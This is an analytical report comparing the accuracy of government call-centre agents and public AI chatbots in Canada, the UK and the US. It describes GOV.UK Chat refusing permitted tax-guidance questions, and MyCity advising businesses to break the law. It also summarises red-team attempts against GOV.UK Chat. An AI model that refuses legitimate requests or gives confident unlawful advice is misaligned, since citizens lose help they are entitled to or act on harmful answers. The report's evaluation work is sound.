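The more often a public body's agents are right without AI drafts, the less those drafts can improve its answers. In Canada, the Auditor General's staff measured agents' accuracy by making 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects taxes and pays benefits, between February and May 2025 and asking general questions. The agency was still only exploring AI support for its agents in February 2026, according to its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), so the results show how accurate the agents were without it.

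The Office of the Auditor General of Canada published the results in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (October 2025). The auditors also listened to recordings of 153 real calls, 51 in each area, and marked general questions separately from those about the caller's own account.

| Area | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, account questions: accurate |
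|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

### How the auditors asked and marked

The auditors made 150 of the calls to the general lines and 17 to a line for the northern territories. In each call they asked up to five questions, none of them about a particular taxpayer's file. Their report does not list the questions, explain how the auditors chose them or give the answers they would accept, so readers can't tell whether the questions were routine or unusually hard. Publishing all the questions would let the agency coach its agents for the next audit, but a few examples showing how answers were marked would have helped a great deal.

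The agency has since said that 50 of the calls concerned individual taxes. The 17% is presumably a share of the answers. It cannot be a share of those 50 calls, because 8 calls would be 16% and 9 would be 18%.

The auditors marked accuracy and completeness separately. At least 23 of every 100 answers about benefits were accurate but left out something the auditors thought the caller needed. A reply that cash gifts count as income, without the condition about future gifts, might fall into this group.

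The recordings show what ordinary callers ask, including easier questions such as the contact details of another office. But only about a fifth of answered calls were general, so the recorded figures for general questions are based on very few cases. For individual taxes, agents' answers were accurate 50% of the time and complete 38% of the time, which would fit 4 and 3 out of 8. Real callers probably got better answers than the auditors did, but the recordings can't show how much better.

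### The agency's reply

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings and all the recommendations but disputed how broadly the findings applied. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, the agency points out that about 80% of calls concern the caller's own account, where the auditors also found high accuracy. An agent can read the status of a benefit application off a screen but must know the rules to answer a question about who qualifies.

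If agents get 93% of account questions on individual taxes right and 17% of general ones, they are right 78% of the time overall. If the figure for general questions is instead the 50% from the recordings, they are right 84% of the time. The opposition MP Gérard Deltell was therefore wrong to say, in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts*, that people who got through received incorrect information four times out of five. But the agency's reply offers little reassurance to people with general questions, which are the ones a chatbot without access to accounts would take over.

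The agency also objected to the small sample. Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for it, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts in December that he would take the agency's own 100,000 reviewed calls over 167 "any day" (*Evidence*, 2025). Yet even if the 17% rested on only 50 independent answers, the true rate would probably lie between 9% and 30%, far below the accuracy of over 87% that the agency had reported since 2019. A large sample also doesn't correct for lenient evaluators. In a sample of the agency's evaluations that the auditors checked, evaluators had rated every business call accurate and complete, while the auditors considered 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. In one call, an evaluator had checked a single answer and missed that the others were wrong.

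A better objection is about how to judge accuracy. The agency argues that general questions often depend on individual circumstances and changing rules, which leaves "less room for precise answers". An agent who replies that the answer depends on the caller's income could be marked wrong if the auditors expected a figure. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened without the auditors' marking scheme, but the agency's own scores have the same problem.

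### Six questions for Charlie

The auditors also tested Charlie, the chatbot the agency announced in 2020, with six questions, two from each area. Charlie selected its replies from prepared scripts and got two of the six right. Other public AI tools, which the auditors do not name, got five right.

Six questions are too few to support firm conclusions. Charlie's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%, and that of the other tools from 36% to nearly 100%. If Charlie and the other tools were equally good, chance alone could produce a gap this wide about one time in seven. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports a 70% "accuracy threshold" from the agency's own tests of Charlie. The result is compatible with that figure, since a chatbot that is right 70% of the time would get two or fewer out of six about one time in 14.

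Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, nevertheless compared Charlie with the agents. She told MPs that its 33% was better than callers with general questions could expect, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*. That is true only when Charlie is compared with the agents' 17% for individual taxes. Charlie's questions came equally from all three areas, and the agents' average over those areas is 42%. The agents did slightly better on this fairer comparison, but reliably distinguishing 33% from 42% would take several hundred questions to each service.

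### What agents' scores rewarded

Managers gave agents a performance score in which the accuracy and completeness of their answers counted for 9%. (The audit's summary gives "less than 9%", but its table gives exactly 9.00%.) Keeping to the schedule and keeping calls short each counted for 22.5%.

Such a score discourages agents from looking things up, because searching lengthens the call. In the test calls, agents put callers on hold while they searched or transferred the call. Hold time made up 32% of conversations about benefits and 29% of those about business taxes, but only 19% of those about individual taxes, where agents were least accurate. Three areas are too few to establish a link, but the pattern is consistent with agents answering from memory to save time. The score would also encourage agents to accept an AI draft quickly.

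The agency spent little time helping agents learn from their mistakes. In 2024–25, it spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls but only 2,200 hours on the resulting coaching, feedback and training, less than half an hour per agent. The auditors also found that when an evaluator noticed wrong information, the agency did not correct it with the caller. Taxpayers who relied on wrong advice may have some legal recourse. But nobody can review a spoken answer before the caller hears it, so the agency can only correct a wrong one by checking afterwards and calling back.

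Staff numbers had fallen too, from 7,782 agents in 2022–23 to 4,547 in March 2025. By the end of May there were 3,530, partly because seasonal contracts had ended. The drop explains the waiting better than it explains the errors, since the Auditor General had already found problems with answers to general questions in 2017, well before these cuts. Hogan told MPs that the audit had probably not uncovered all the root causes.

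### Right answers per person asking

Of more than 32 million calls in 2024–25, about 10.4 million reached an agent, after an average wait of 31 minutes. The phone system sent 8.6 million to automated services without offering an agent, and callers abandoned 7.6 million. Many people called repeatedly, but the agency was answering a similar share of individual callers, about 35%, before it hired more staff in autumn 2025.

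The share of people who get a right answer, out of everyone who tried, is the share who get through multiplied by the share of answers that are right. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 people with a general question, on the assumption that a chatbot always replies.

| Service | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, 2024–25 (32% get through, 42% accuracy) | 136 | 186 | 678 |
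| Charlie (33% accuracy in six questions) | 333 | 667 | 0 |
| Agents, 2026 (79% get through, 94% accuracy) | 743 | 47 | 210 |
| Generative chatbot (90% accuracy) | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The agents' answers in 2024–25 were more accurate than Charlie's, but Charlie would have given a correct answer to more than twice as many people. Even if the agents had made no mistakes, they would have helped only 322 of 1,000 people, because the rest would not have got through.

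Charlie would also have given 481 more people a wrong answer. Suppose that a wrong answer does *h* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and that no answer counts as zero. The agents' service is then worth 136 − 186*h* and Charlie's 333 − 667*h*, so Charlie is the better service only if *h* is below about 0.4. It may well be that low for a question about office hours, but it is probably higher for one about a filing deadline, because a wrong answer will stop people who might otherwise have kept looking.

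The last two rows use the agency's own figures for 2025 and 2026, which no outsider has tested. The agents are again more accurate, and the chatbot again gives more people a right answer. But because both services are much better, the chatbot now comes out ahead unless a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

However, many people never open the chatbot. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026), the chatbot answered about 657,000 questions during the 2026 filing season, while the contact centres received over 6.5 million calls. Most of those callers presumably had questions about their own accounts, which the chatbot cannot answer. Some may prefer to talk to a person.

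### The generative chatbot

The agency launched the generative chatbot in March 2025 and later retired Charlie, according to CFJC Today's *It's the first tax season since the CRA revamped its services* (2026). In November 2025, the agency expanded the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000. The headline of Nardi's December 2025 article calls the chatbot "new" and wrong most of the time, but the auditors had put their six questions to the scripted version.

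The new chatbot scored "approximately 90%" in tests before its release. The agency told Parliament that it could not determine exactly how many live answers had been correct without reviewing every transcript. But if experts marked 400 conversations chosen at random, they could estimate an accuracy of around 90% to within about three percentage points without reviewing the rest.

Storage may be a more serious obstacle. The Canada Revenue Agency tells users in *CRA's online chat services* that it keeps their questions to the chatbot only temporarily, whereas it stores chats with human agents for quality checks. It also warns that using the chatbot's information is "at your own risk". The chatbot on public web pages cannot connect users to an agent. Users who have signed in to their tax account can ask for an agent on weekdays, and the chatbot then gives the agent a summary of the conversation.

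Governments can measure a chatbot's accuracy. The Government of Canada (2025) did so in three trials of AI Answers, a separate chatbot that covers several departments, including the tax agency. Accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7% over 7,851 questions. Experts evaluated 30% of the answers, or more than 2,000, although many of the questions may have been simpler than the auditors' tax questions.

### A second set of figures for agents

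By mid-2026 the Canada Revenue Agency was reporting much better results for its agents. *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* gives their accuracy as 94% for general questions, based on 42,062 evaluations, and 91% for account questions. The agency answered 79% of callers in the period ending 12 June 2026.

The agents may have improved, since the agency has changed their training and coaching. But those changes began in September 2025, so if the new figures cover all of 2025, the changes can explain at most part of the gap between 42% and 94%. The agency also revised how it evaluates accuracy, which makes the old and new scores hard to compare. General questions now score higher than account questions, the reverse of what the auditors found for individual taxes and benefits. Easier questions or more generous marking could produce that result.

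François Boileau, the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, raised a similar concern in the Government of Canada's *Service Improvement Request*, which asks the agency to publish its method and set a target for accuracy. He also wants figures for waiting times and redirected calls, which the share of callers answered does not show. For instance, the agency sends callers to the phone menu if they would have to wait more than half an hour, and someone who gets through on the third attempt that week still counts as answered. Repeating the auditors' test calls would be the simplest way to find out how much the answers have improved.

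### AI help for the agents

Bob Hamilton, the agency's commissioner, told MPs in October 2025 that AI could help agents sort through the information they need to answer quickly and accurately. A new phone platform, due in 2026, is supposed to make better tools possible. The agency has not published results for AI suggestions to agents. Boileau cautiously supports the idea. He told The Canadian Press that AI might help agents understand an issue and see what the agency had said in similar cases, but that people should still make the decisions on tax accounts (*Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation*, 2026).

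Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in privacy technologies, argues that the agency should get its human answers right before it relies on AI, according to Barrie 360. He has a point about measurement, because an agency that cannot reliably mark its agents' answers cannot reliably mark a chatbot's either. But suggestions can help most when baseline accuracy is low. If Canadian agents treated suggestions that were 90% accurate as the Los Angeles advisers treated theirs, keeping 72.9% of the right ones and correcting 18.5% of the wrong ones, they would give a right answer about 67% of the time. That is far better than 42%, though well below the suggestions' 90% accuracy. The estimate is rough, partly because Canadian agents can look up the rules.

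### Current models on benefit questions

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests newer models than the auditors did, and on many more questions. It has 459 questions about SNAP, the American food benefit, and the published scores come from 230 of them. Each question has about seven expert-approved criteria for a good answer. One AI system plays the client and answers follow-up questions, and another marks the conversation. As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. The best model in the original study, published in June, scored 68.1%.

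These figures are not directly comparable with the Canadian ones, because the subject is different and because the score is the share of criteria a model meets rather than the share of questions it gets right. If a model had an independent 77% chance of meeting each of seven criteria, only 16% of its answers would meet all seven. If its failures were clustered in a few bad answers, the share of answers meeting all seven could be close to 77%. The benchmark therefore measures something between accuracy and completeness, as the auditors used those terms.

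A published example shows how a useful answer can lose marks. A client asks how long unspent benefits stay on her card in Missouri after she stops qualifying. The criteria require the answer to give Missouri's rule, which is that benefits expire 274 days after the state issues them, even if she keeps using the card. The model's answer contained both rules that federal law allows, a statement that it could not confirm which one Missouri uses, and advice to plan for the stricter one. This presumably fails the criterion about Missouri, but a client who followed the advice would not lose any benefits.

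The marking is also imperfect, as the AI judge agreed with experts on 80.6% of the criteria they both marked and was more often too strict than too lenient. Vals AI concludes that even the leading models are far from good enough to answer unsupervised. That may be right, but no caseworkers took the test, so the benchmark cannot show whether a client would get better answers by phoning an office.

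Follow-up questions raised scores the most. In the June study, the models scored 28% on average when they had to answer immediately without searching the web. Web search raised this to 33%, follow-up questions to 53%, and both together to 58%. Asking follow-up questions is harder for the Canadian chatbot than for a phone agent, because many tax answers depend on age or income and the chatbot tells users not to enter their date of birth or financial details.

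A model that scores well can also be slow. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 30 minutes on each benchmark question, almost as long as Canadian callers waited for an agent in 2024–25. It could draft a reply to a letter for an agent to check the next morning, but it would be little help to an agent during a call.

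## GOV.UK Chat: AI answers sent to the public without review

Britain's GOV.UK Chat has a wider scope than the Canadian tax agency's chatbot, which covers the work of one agency. It takes questions on nearly everything the central government publishes guidance about, from passports to pensions, and since May 2026 anyone who installs the government's phone app can use it. Its answers go straight to the citizen, and it cannot yet pass a question to a human agent. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, relies on testing the system before release and checking some of its answers afterwards.

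### From question to answer

Suppose a retired man tells GOV.UK Chat that his pension is £33,000 and asks, "do I need to give you back my heating payment?" He means the Winter Fuel Payment, which the tax authority, HMRC, takes back from pensioners with higher incomes. The question comes from *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an account of a trial by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes. The Government Digital Service explains what the system does with such a question in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in *DSIT*, a transparency record from the 2025 pilot.

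First, a filter rejects the question if it contains a phone number, email address or card number, but it allows the man's income. A language model then sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or something that published guidance can answer. If the wording is ambiguous, the system can ask him to clarify.

The system then searches for relevant passages. GDS has split about 100,000 web pages into some 700,000 passages and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the most similar numbers. A question about a "heating payment" can therefore lead to pages on the Winter Fuel Payment even though the wording differs. The ranking also favours more current and relevant document types.

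One of Anthropic's Claude models receives the best passages, with instructions to answer only from them. If they cover only part of the question, it can write a partial answer. A language model then checks the draft for advice and for unsuitable tone or language, and the system withholds any draft that fails. The descriptions of this check also mention "quality", but not a comparison of each statement with its source. The man gets his answer with links to its source pages.

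Under "Human review", the transparency record mentions only users, whom the Government Digital Service (GDS) encourages to open the linked pages and verify the answer. Users must also accept terms, set out in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), that make them responsible for checking accuracy. Who bears the loss if they don't check is a separate legal question.

### From prototype to launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023, using a model from OpenAI. A dozen people tried it, and then GDS invited 1,000 more. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reported that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK and that a few contained invented information. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

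GDS later switched to Anthropic's models and ran two larger pilots. The first began in November 2024 on the website, where selected business pages linked to the chatbot, according to a reply under the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The second was in the app.

| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published |
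| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, four weeks in 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unpublicised release in the app, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 |

The official launch followed on 14 May 2026. The app then had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so only about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot during the quiet release.

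In August, the Government Digital Service (GDS) still called the chatbot experimental. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens, including one with a warning that AI can make mistakes and that users should check the sources. The team's next task was to help people with little experience of AI ask their first question. GDS also planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the website later in 2026.

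### Testing instead of reading

GDS keeps a set of test questions with ideal answers and scores the chatbot against them after each change. A language model does much of the scoring. Two of the measures are factual precision, roughly the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the ideal answer's facts that the chatbot included. Suppose the ideal reply to the pensioner contains four facts: the threshold is £35,000, all his taxable income counts, his partner's income does not count, and HMRC usually collects the money through his tax code. A reply with only the first and last would score 100% for precision but 50% for recall, because precision does not measure omissions.

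People mark answers too. In the website pilot they scored 1,084 questions and their answers, and in the app pilot GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. Experts from other departments helped with some of the marking. Since the launch, automatic monitoring has flagged possible problems for staff, but by then the user has read the answer.

Testing has advantages over review. It doesn't tire anyone, GDS can rerun the test questions whenever it changes the model, and an improvement reaches every later user. But a test can show only that about one answer in ten fails, not whether the pensioner's answer is one of them. GDS also rules out fixes aimed at single questions because the chatbot covers too many pages, whereas a supervisor at Citizens Advice can correct a bad draft.

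The team also asked specialists from the government's AI Security Institute and from i.AI, the unit that helped to develop Caddy, to try to provoke harmful or inappropriate answers. Users made 508 such attempts during the two pilots, and the safeguards stopped them all, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. These tests do more to protect the government from embarrassment than to protect a pensioner who asks an ordinary question in good faith.

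The last safeguard is a limit on topics, under which the chatbot should not give advice. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked three times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, then rephrased the question. The chatbot refused all four times, although published guidance covers many of the rules she needed. Yet it told LITRG's imaginary pensioner, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment", which sounds very much like advice on his own case. The limit seems to depend more on how people phrase a question than on the harm a wrong answer could do.

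### What the 90% includes

The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) defines an accurate answer as one that meets all the standards of published content. An answer that addresses only part of a question counts as a failure. This is stricter than the Canadian auditors' measure of accuracy, because they scored completeness separately.

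Out of 100,000 answers, 10,000 would fail. GDS says the failures are "often" partial answers but gives no breakdown. If three quarters were correct but incomplete, 7,500 people would get a true answer with something missing and 2,500 would get a false statement. Many of the 7,500 would come to no harm because the missing part wouldn't apply to them.

The chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gives, 100,000 in-scope questions would lead to 79,200 accurate answers and 8,800 inaccurate ones, while 12,000 questions would go unanswered.

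The rise from 76% is harder to interpret, because GDS does not report whether both figures come from the same questions. Experts and automated tools produced the scores together, in unknown proportions, and automated marking can differ from experts' marking, as it did in Vals AI's benchmark. GDS compares its score with those of consumer AI assistants, which do worse on government questions, but not with the accuracy of helpline agents. A comparison with agents would be more useful for deciding whether people should ask the chatbot or phone the helpline.

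The figure for usefulness is weaker. GDS found that 73% of app users considered the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, apparently based on 45 survey responses. With a sample that small, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. In the 2023 pilot, nearly 70% of 157 respondents called the answers useful, even though GDS itself thought they were too inaccurate. Either the later users had higher expectations, or how useful people find the answers depends rather little on accuracy.

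LITRG's testing suggested that accuracy on tax questions was below 90%. The group did not publish its score or the number of questions, and it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. In a trial of 20 questions, for example, a chatbot that is 90% accurate would get four or more wrong by chance about 13% of the time. But LITRG's and GDS's findings could easily both be right. If a third of all questions concerned tax and the chatbot got 80% of those right and 95% of the others, its overall accuracy would be 90%. Scores for each topic would show whether accuracy is lower on tax, which is among the subjects people ask about most.

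### Two answers with a condition missing

LITRG asked whether someone who gives a house to a sister has to pay capital gains tax, the tax on the increase in an asset's value. The chatbot answered that no tax would be due. The official guide, *Capital Gains Tax*, exempts gifts to a husband, wife or civil partner, with some conditions, and has a single line for most other people: "The normal rules apply for gifts to others." According to a separate page of the guide, the giver must use the market value on the date of the gift.

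Suppose a woman buys a flat for £150,000, lets it to tenants, and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000. She receives nothing, but for tax purposes she has made a gain of £100,000. If she had always lived there herself, a relief for people's own homes would usually remove the tax, and the chatbot's "no" would have been right. The outcome depends on whether she lived in the flat, which she had no reason to mention. She probably thought it was decisive that no money changed hands, but that does not exempt her from the tax.

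LITRG did not investigate how the error arose. The search may have returned the passages on exempt gifts, which state repeatedly that people do not pay, and missed the page on market value. The model would then have given a wrong answer even though it followed its instructions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot does not draw on HMRC's manuals, which contain the more detailed rules. This limits the chatbot in difficult cases but does not excuse the error here, because the two public pages contain enough to warn her.

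The pensioner's answer was better. His £33,000 is below the threshold, so "no" is correct if he has no other income. The official page, *If your income is over £35,000*, applies the threshold to total income, so £2,100 of interest from an ordinary savings account would put him over it. The word "pension" can also cause mistakes. In a worked example in the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Winter fuel payment charge*, Lucy gets £24,000 from a workplace pension, £12,000 from the state pension and £600 in taxable interest, so she has to repay. If she thought of the workplace pension as "my pension" and typed £24,000, a chatbot that compared this figure with the threshold would wrongly tell her that she didn't have to repay.

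Further down, the chatbot did suggest that the man check whether his income was over the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance. Someone marking the answer for accuracy might pass it, because the full text contains everything he needs. LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

The two errors also differ greatly in cost. HMRC usually recovers the winter payment through the tax code, so the pensioner faces an unwelcome deduction. The woman with the flat could owe tax on £100,000 without having received any money to pay it. Each error would count as at most one failure in an accuracy rate.

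Which? found a similar omission in an answer on rental income. The chatbot explained that the first £1,000 of rent is free of tax, but not that a landlord has to choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord with £3,000 of expenses could easily deduct both by mistake, £4,000 in total. By contrast, LITRG was impressed by the reply to a question about £5,000 of bank interest. The reply gave the relevant £10,000 threshold for filing a tax return, mentioned that other circumstances might require one, and explained how the tax would otherwise be collected. So the chatbot can supply conditions that the user left out, but not reliably.

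### The case for answering directly

The government's main argument is speed. Its press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) contrasts answers within seconds, at any hour, with long waits on hold and a search through 80,000 pages of guidance. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in GDS's tests. Answers checked by a person could not arrive nearly that fast, even with staff on duty all night.

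Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the release cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. The helplines would stay open, and agents would have more time for complex cases. If 50,000 of those questions moved to the chatbot each day and an agent needed two minutes to review each answer, the time assumed earlier for an easy Caddy draft, review would take about 1,670 hours a day. That would occupy some 240 people working seven hours each, which a government could afford. The stronger objections to review are that each user would have to wait, and that reviewers of drafts this accurate might make more answers worse than they improve, as the Los Angeles results suggest.

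Direct answering may also reach people who would never have rung. The release gives the example of retired people who don't claim what they are owed because they haven't heard of it or find the process daunting. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes how a new parent who asks what help is available can get one reply that combines support from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department. An agent on one department's helpline might not know the others' schemes. For people who would not have rung, an incomplete answer is often much better than none, provided it leads them to the claim form.

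The relief for helplines is still a hope. GOV.UK Chat received 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before the launch, or about 300 a day. At that volume, two people could have read every answer on the day it went out, which would have given GDS a complete error count instead of an estimate. The "up to half" figure may be optimistic, because a chatbot without access to personal records cannot deal with someone's own account, which is the subject of most calls to the Canadian tax agency. Most comments under GDS's December 2025 post come from people who wanted help with their own affairs, such as a refund, a failed login or a changed phone number.

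The comparison with hold times also leaves out GOV.UK's own search. According to GDS's transparency record, the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing the site but only "comparable" to searching it. The people who depend most on helplines may also be the least able to switch. The chatbot requires a login and a fairly recent smartphone (iOS 16 or Android 10 or later, according to Computer Weekly). It does not offer translation, because GDS cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

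### Applicants who trust the answer

When AI answers are sent without review, users have to supply the right details and check the reply themselves. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people who need benefits might approach this. They interviewed ten Americans who had applied for SNAP food benefits and been refused at least once. Each tried a chatbot that the researchers had built using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a state's official policy manual. GOV.UK Chat similarly relies on official guidance.

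Both the chatbot and the interviewers warned that the chatbot's answers could be wrong, but five of the ten participants still accepted them without wanting to check. Others were more careful, and one would have looked for the official website and rung the benefits office. With a sample of ten, the true share of people who would not check could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Nine participants had a degree, and the researchers recruited the group online, so they were probably better equipped to check than most applicants. But the answers had no consequences for them in an interview, and they might have taken more care with a real claim.

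Their reasons for liking the chatbot support the government's case. One would gladly use it to avoid an hour on hold. Another expected to feel less watched and freer to ask anything, and a third liked being able to ask questions all day without bothering anyone. People who feel at ease may mention more of their circumstances, which could help with missing details, but they still have to know which ones are relevant.

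Opinions of caseworkers were just as mixed. One participant accused a caseworker of recording a false income of tens of thousands of dollars and thought an AI would be neutral, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience. Another had no lease to prove his housing costs and might not have known how to put the problem into a question, but his caseworker suggested a different kind of proof. Jo and colleagues point out that participants formed these preferences without evidence of how accurate caseworkers or AI were, and recommend publishing accuracy rates for both.

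GOV.UK Chat seems to lack what the caseworker contributed. It can ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but the pensioner's question looks clear. GDS is exploring a handover to departmental staff, and HMRC's digital assistant can already pass some users to an adviser. But a handover would probably not help the pensioner, because a confident "no" gives him no reason to ask for one.

A change to the wording might help him more. GDS could instruct the model to begin any answer that depends on a threshold with the condition, for example "Only if your total income, including savings interest, is over £35,000". This would work for thousands of questions, so it fits GDS's rule against fixes for single questions. The team could test it by leaving a decisive fact out of questions and counting how often the chatbot's first sentence mentions that fact.

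## MyCity and America.gov: correcting chatbots that speak for a government

Testing before release misses some errors, so a public body whose chatbot answers citizens directly also has to correct it after launch. New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online for almost two years after journalists found it advising businesses to break the law. The US federal chatbot America.gov, by contrast, began refusing some political questions within hours of its launch, after giving answers that contradicted President Trump.

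### Unlawful advice on an official website

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners check the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, a new portal for city services. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published their tests of it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, the chatbot answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also told businesses that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

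These errors are harder to excuse than GOV.UK Chat's errors about the flat and the heating payment, where the user had left out a decisive fact. A restaurant owner who asks about tips has given the chatbot all the information it needs to answer correctly.

Mayor Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said (Offenhartz 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Within days of the first report, the chatbot was giving new wrong answers, for instance that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it told the customers. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

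Adams was partly right, because users do find errors that testers miss. But a user who believes the chatbot's wrong answer about tips will not report it, and may act on it for months.

The city strengthened its warnings and told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. It improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Later, users had to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking a question. Under these warnings, business owners who came to the city's own website to learn the rules were expected to check them elsewhere. Jevin West, who studies misinformation, told Offenhartz that people give government "a different level of trust".

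### Two ways to count fifty complaints

In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to the subjects covered by 311, its general information service. Later that year the city's financial watchdog tested it for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). (The audit dates the launch to September 2023, a month earlier than Offenhartz does.)

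When the auditors asked twice where a restaurant could put its trash, the chatbot first replied that it knew only about city government topics, then gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors note that this sensitivity to wording may particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

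The city's technology office had itself reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23, including one about how to apply for childcare. The narrowing of topics after 2024 may have caused some of these refusals. A refusal does less harm than unlawful advice, but a chatbot that refuses questions about business licences is of little use to businesses. The auditors also retested answers that the press had exposed, but did not report whether the one about tips was now correct.

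The office put the chatbot's accuracy at over 95%. The auditors noticed that the office had divided by the number of questions its system recorded, which was smaller than the number users had asked. With all questions included, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%.

The auditors and the office also disagreed about how much of the feedback was negative. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback and the office reported about 2.25%, though neither figure measures accuracy. Both probably come from much the same ratings, since 50 is 71% of 70 and 2.3% of 2,200. The auditors' figure overstates dissatisfaction if annoyed users are more likely to rate answers, and the office's figure counts every unrated answer as satisfactory.

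The number of questions is more revealing than the ratings, because at about 35 a day a single agent could have read every answer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another computer scientist, warned in 2024 that a city that replaces a person with a chatbot will "lose accountability while not getting anything in return". That is too strong for a busy service but nearly true for one that gets so few questions.

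The auditors recommended that the office make structured attempts to provoke wrong or inconsistent answers. The office rejected the recommendation, saying it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

### A budget cut ends the test

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, announced the chatbot's removal while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports and suggested removing the chatbot to save money. The Markup reported that building the chatbot's foundations alone cost nearly $600,000, but could not establish what it cost to maintain. The $100 million sometimes cited is the cost of the whole MyCity portal. Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the budget gap, and Mamdani presented the chatbot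 as an example of careless spending without presenting its removal as a solution to the gap.

By 4 February 2026 the chatbot was offline. Its page displayed a notice that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. A restaurant owner who had been taking workers' tips on the chatbot's advice would not learn from this notice that the advice was wrong.

### America.gov's first two days

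Trump unveiled America.gov on 29 September 2026. The site draws on more than 29,000 official sources, and Google is its technology partner, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). People don't need an account to ask about benefits, fees and deadlines, or to upload an agency letter and ask what it means. The site describes itself as politically neutral and advises users to double-check important information.

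For now, America.gov only gives information. From early 2027, people should also be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there, including enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* that Trump signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site.

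Journalists immediately asked the America.gov chatbot about Trump's favourite claims. It answered that fraud had not changed the result of the 2020 election and that the Constitution bars a third term. It later began refusing some of the questions it had answered. Four accounts record when this happened: Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, for the Associated Press; Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*; Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, for Axios; and an AFP story in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

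| Time | Question | Response | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down? | Not sharply, according to official data | Legum |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | The 2020 election, again | Refused as political | Weissert |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices, again | Refused | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Other claims by Trump | Answered | Legum |
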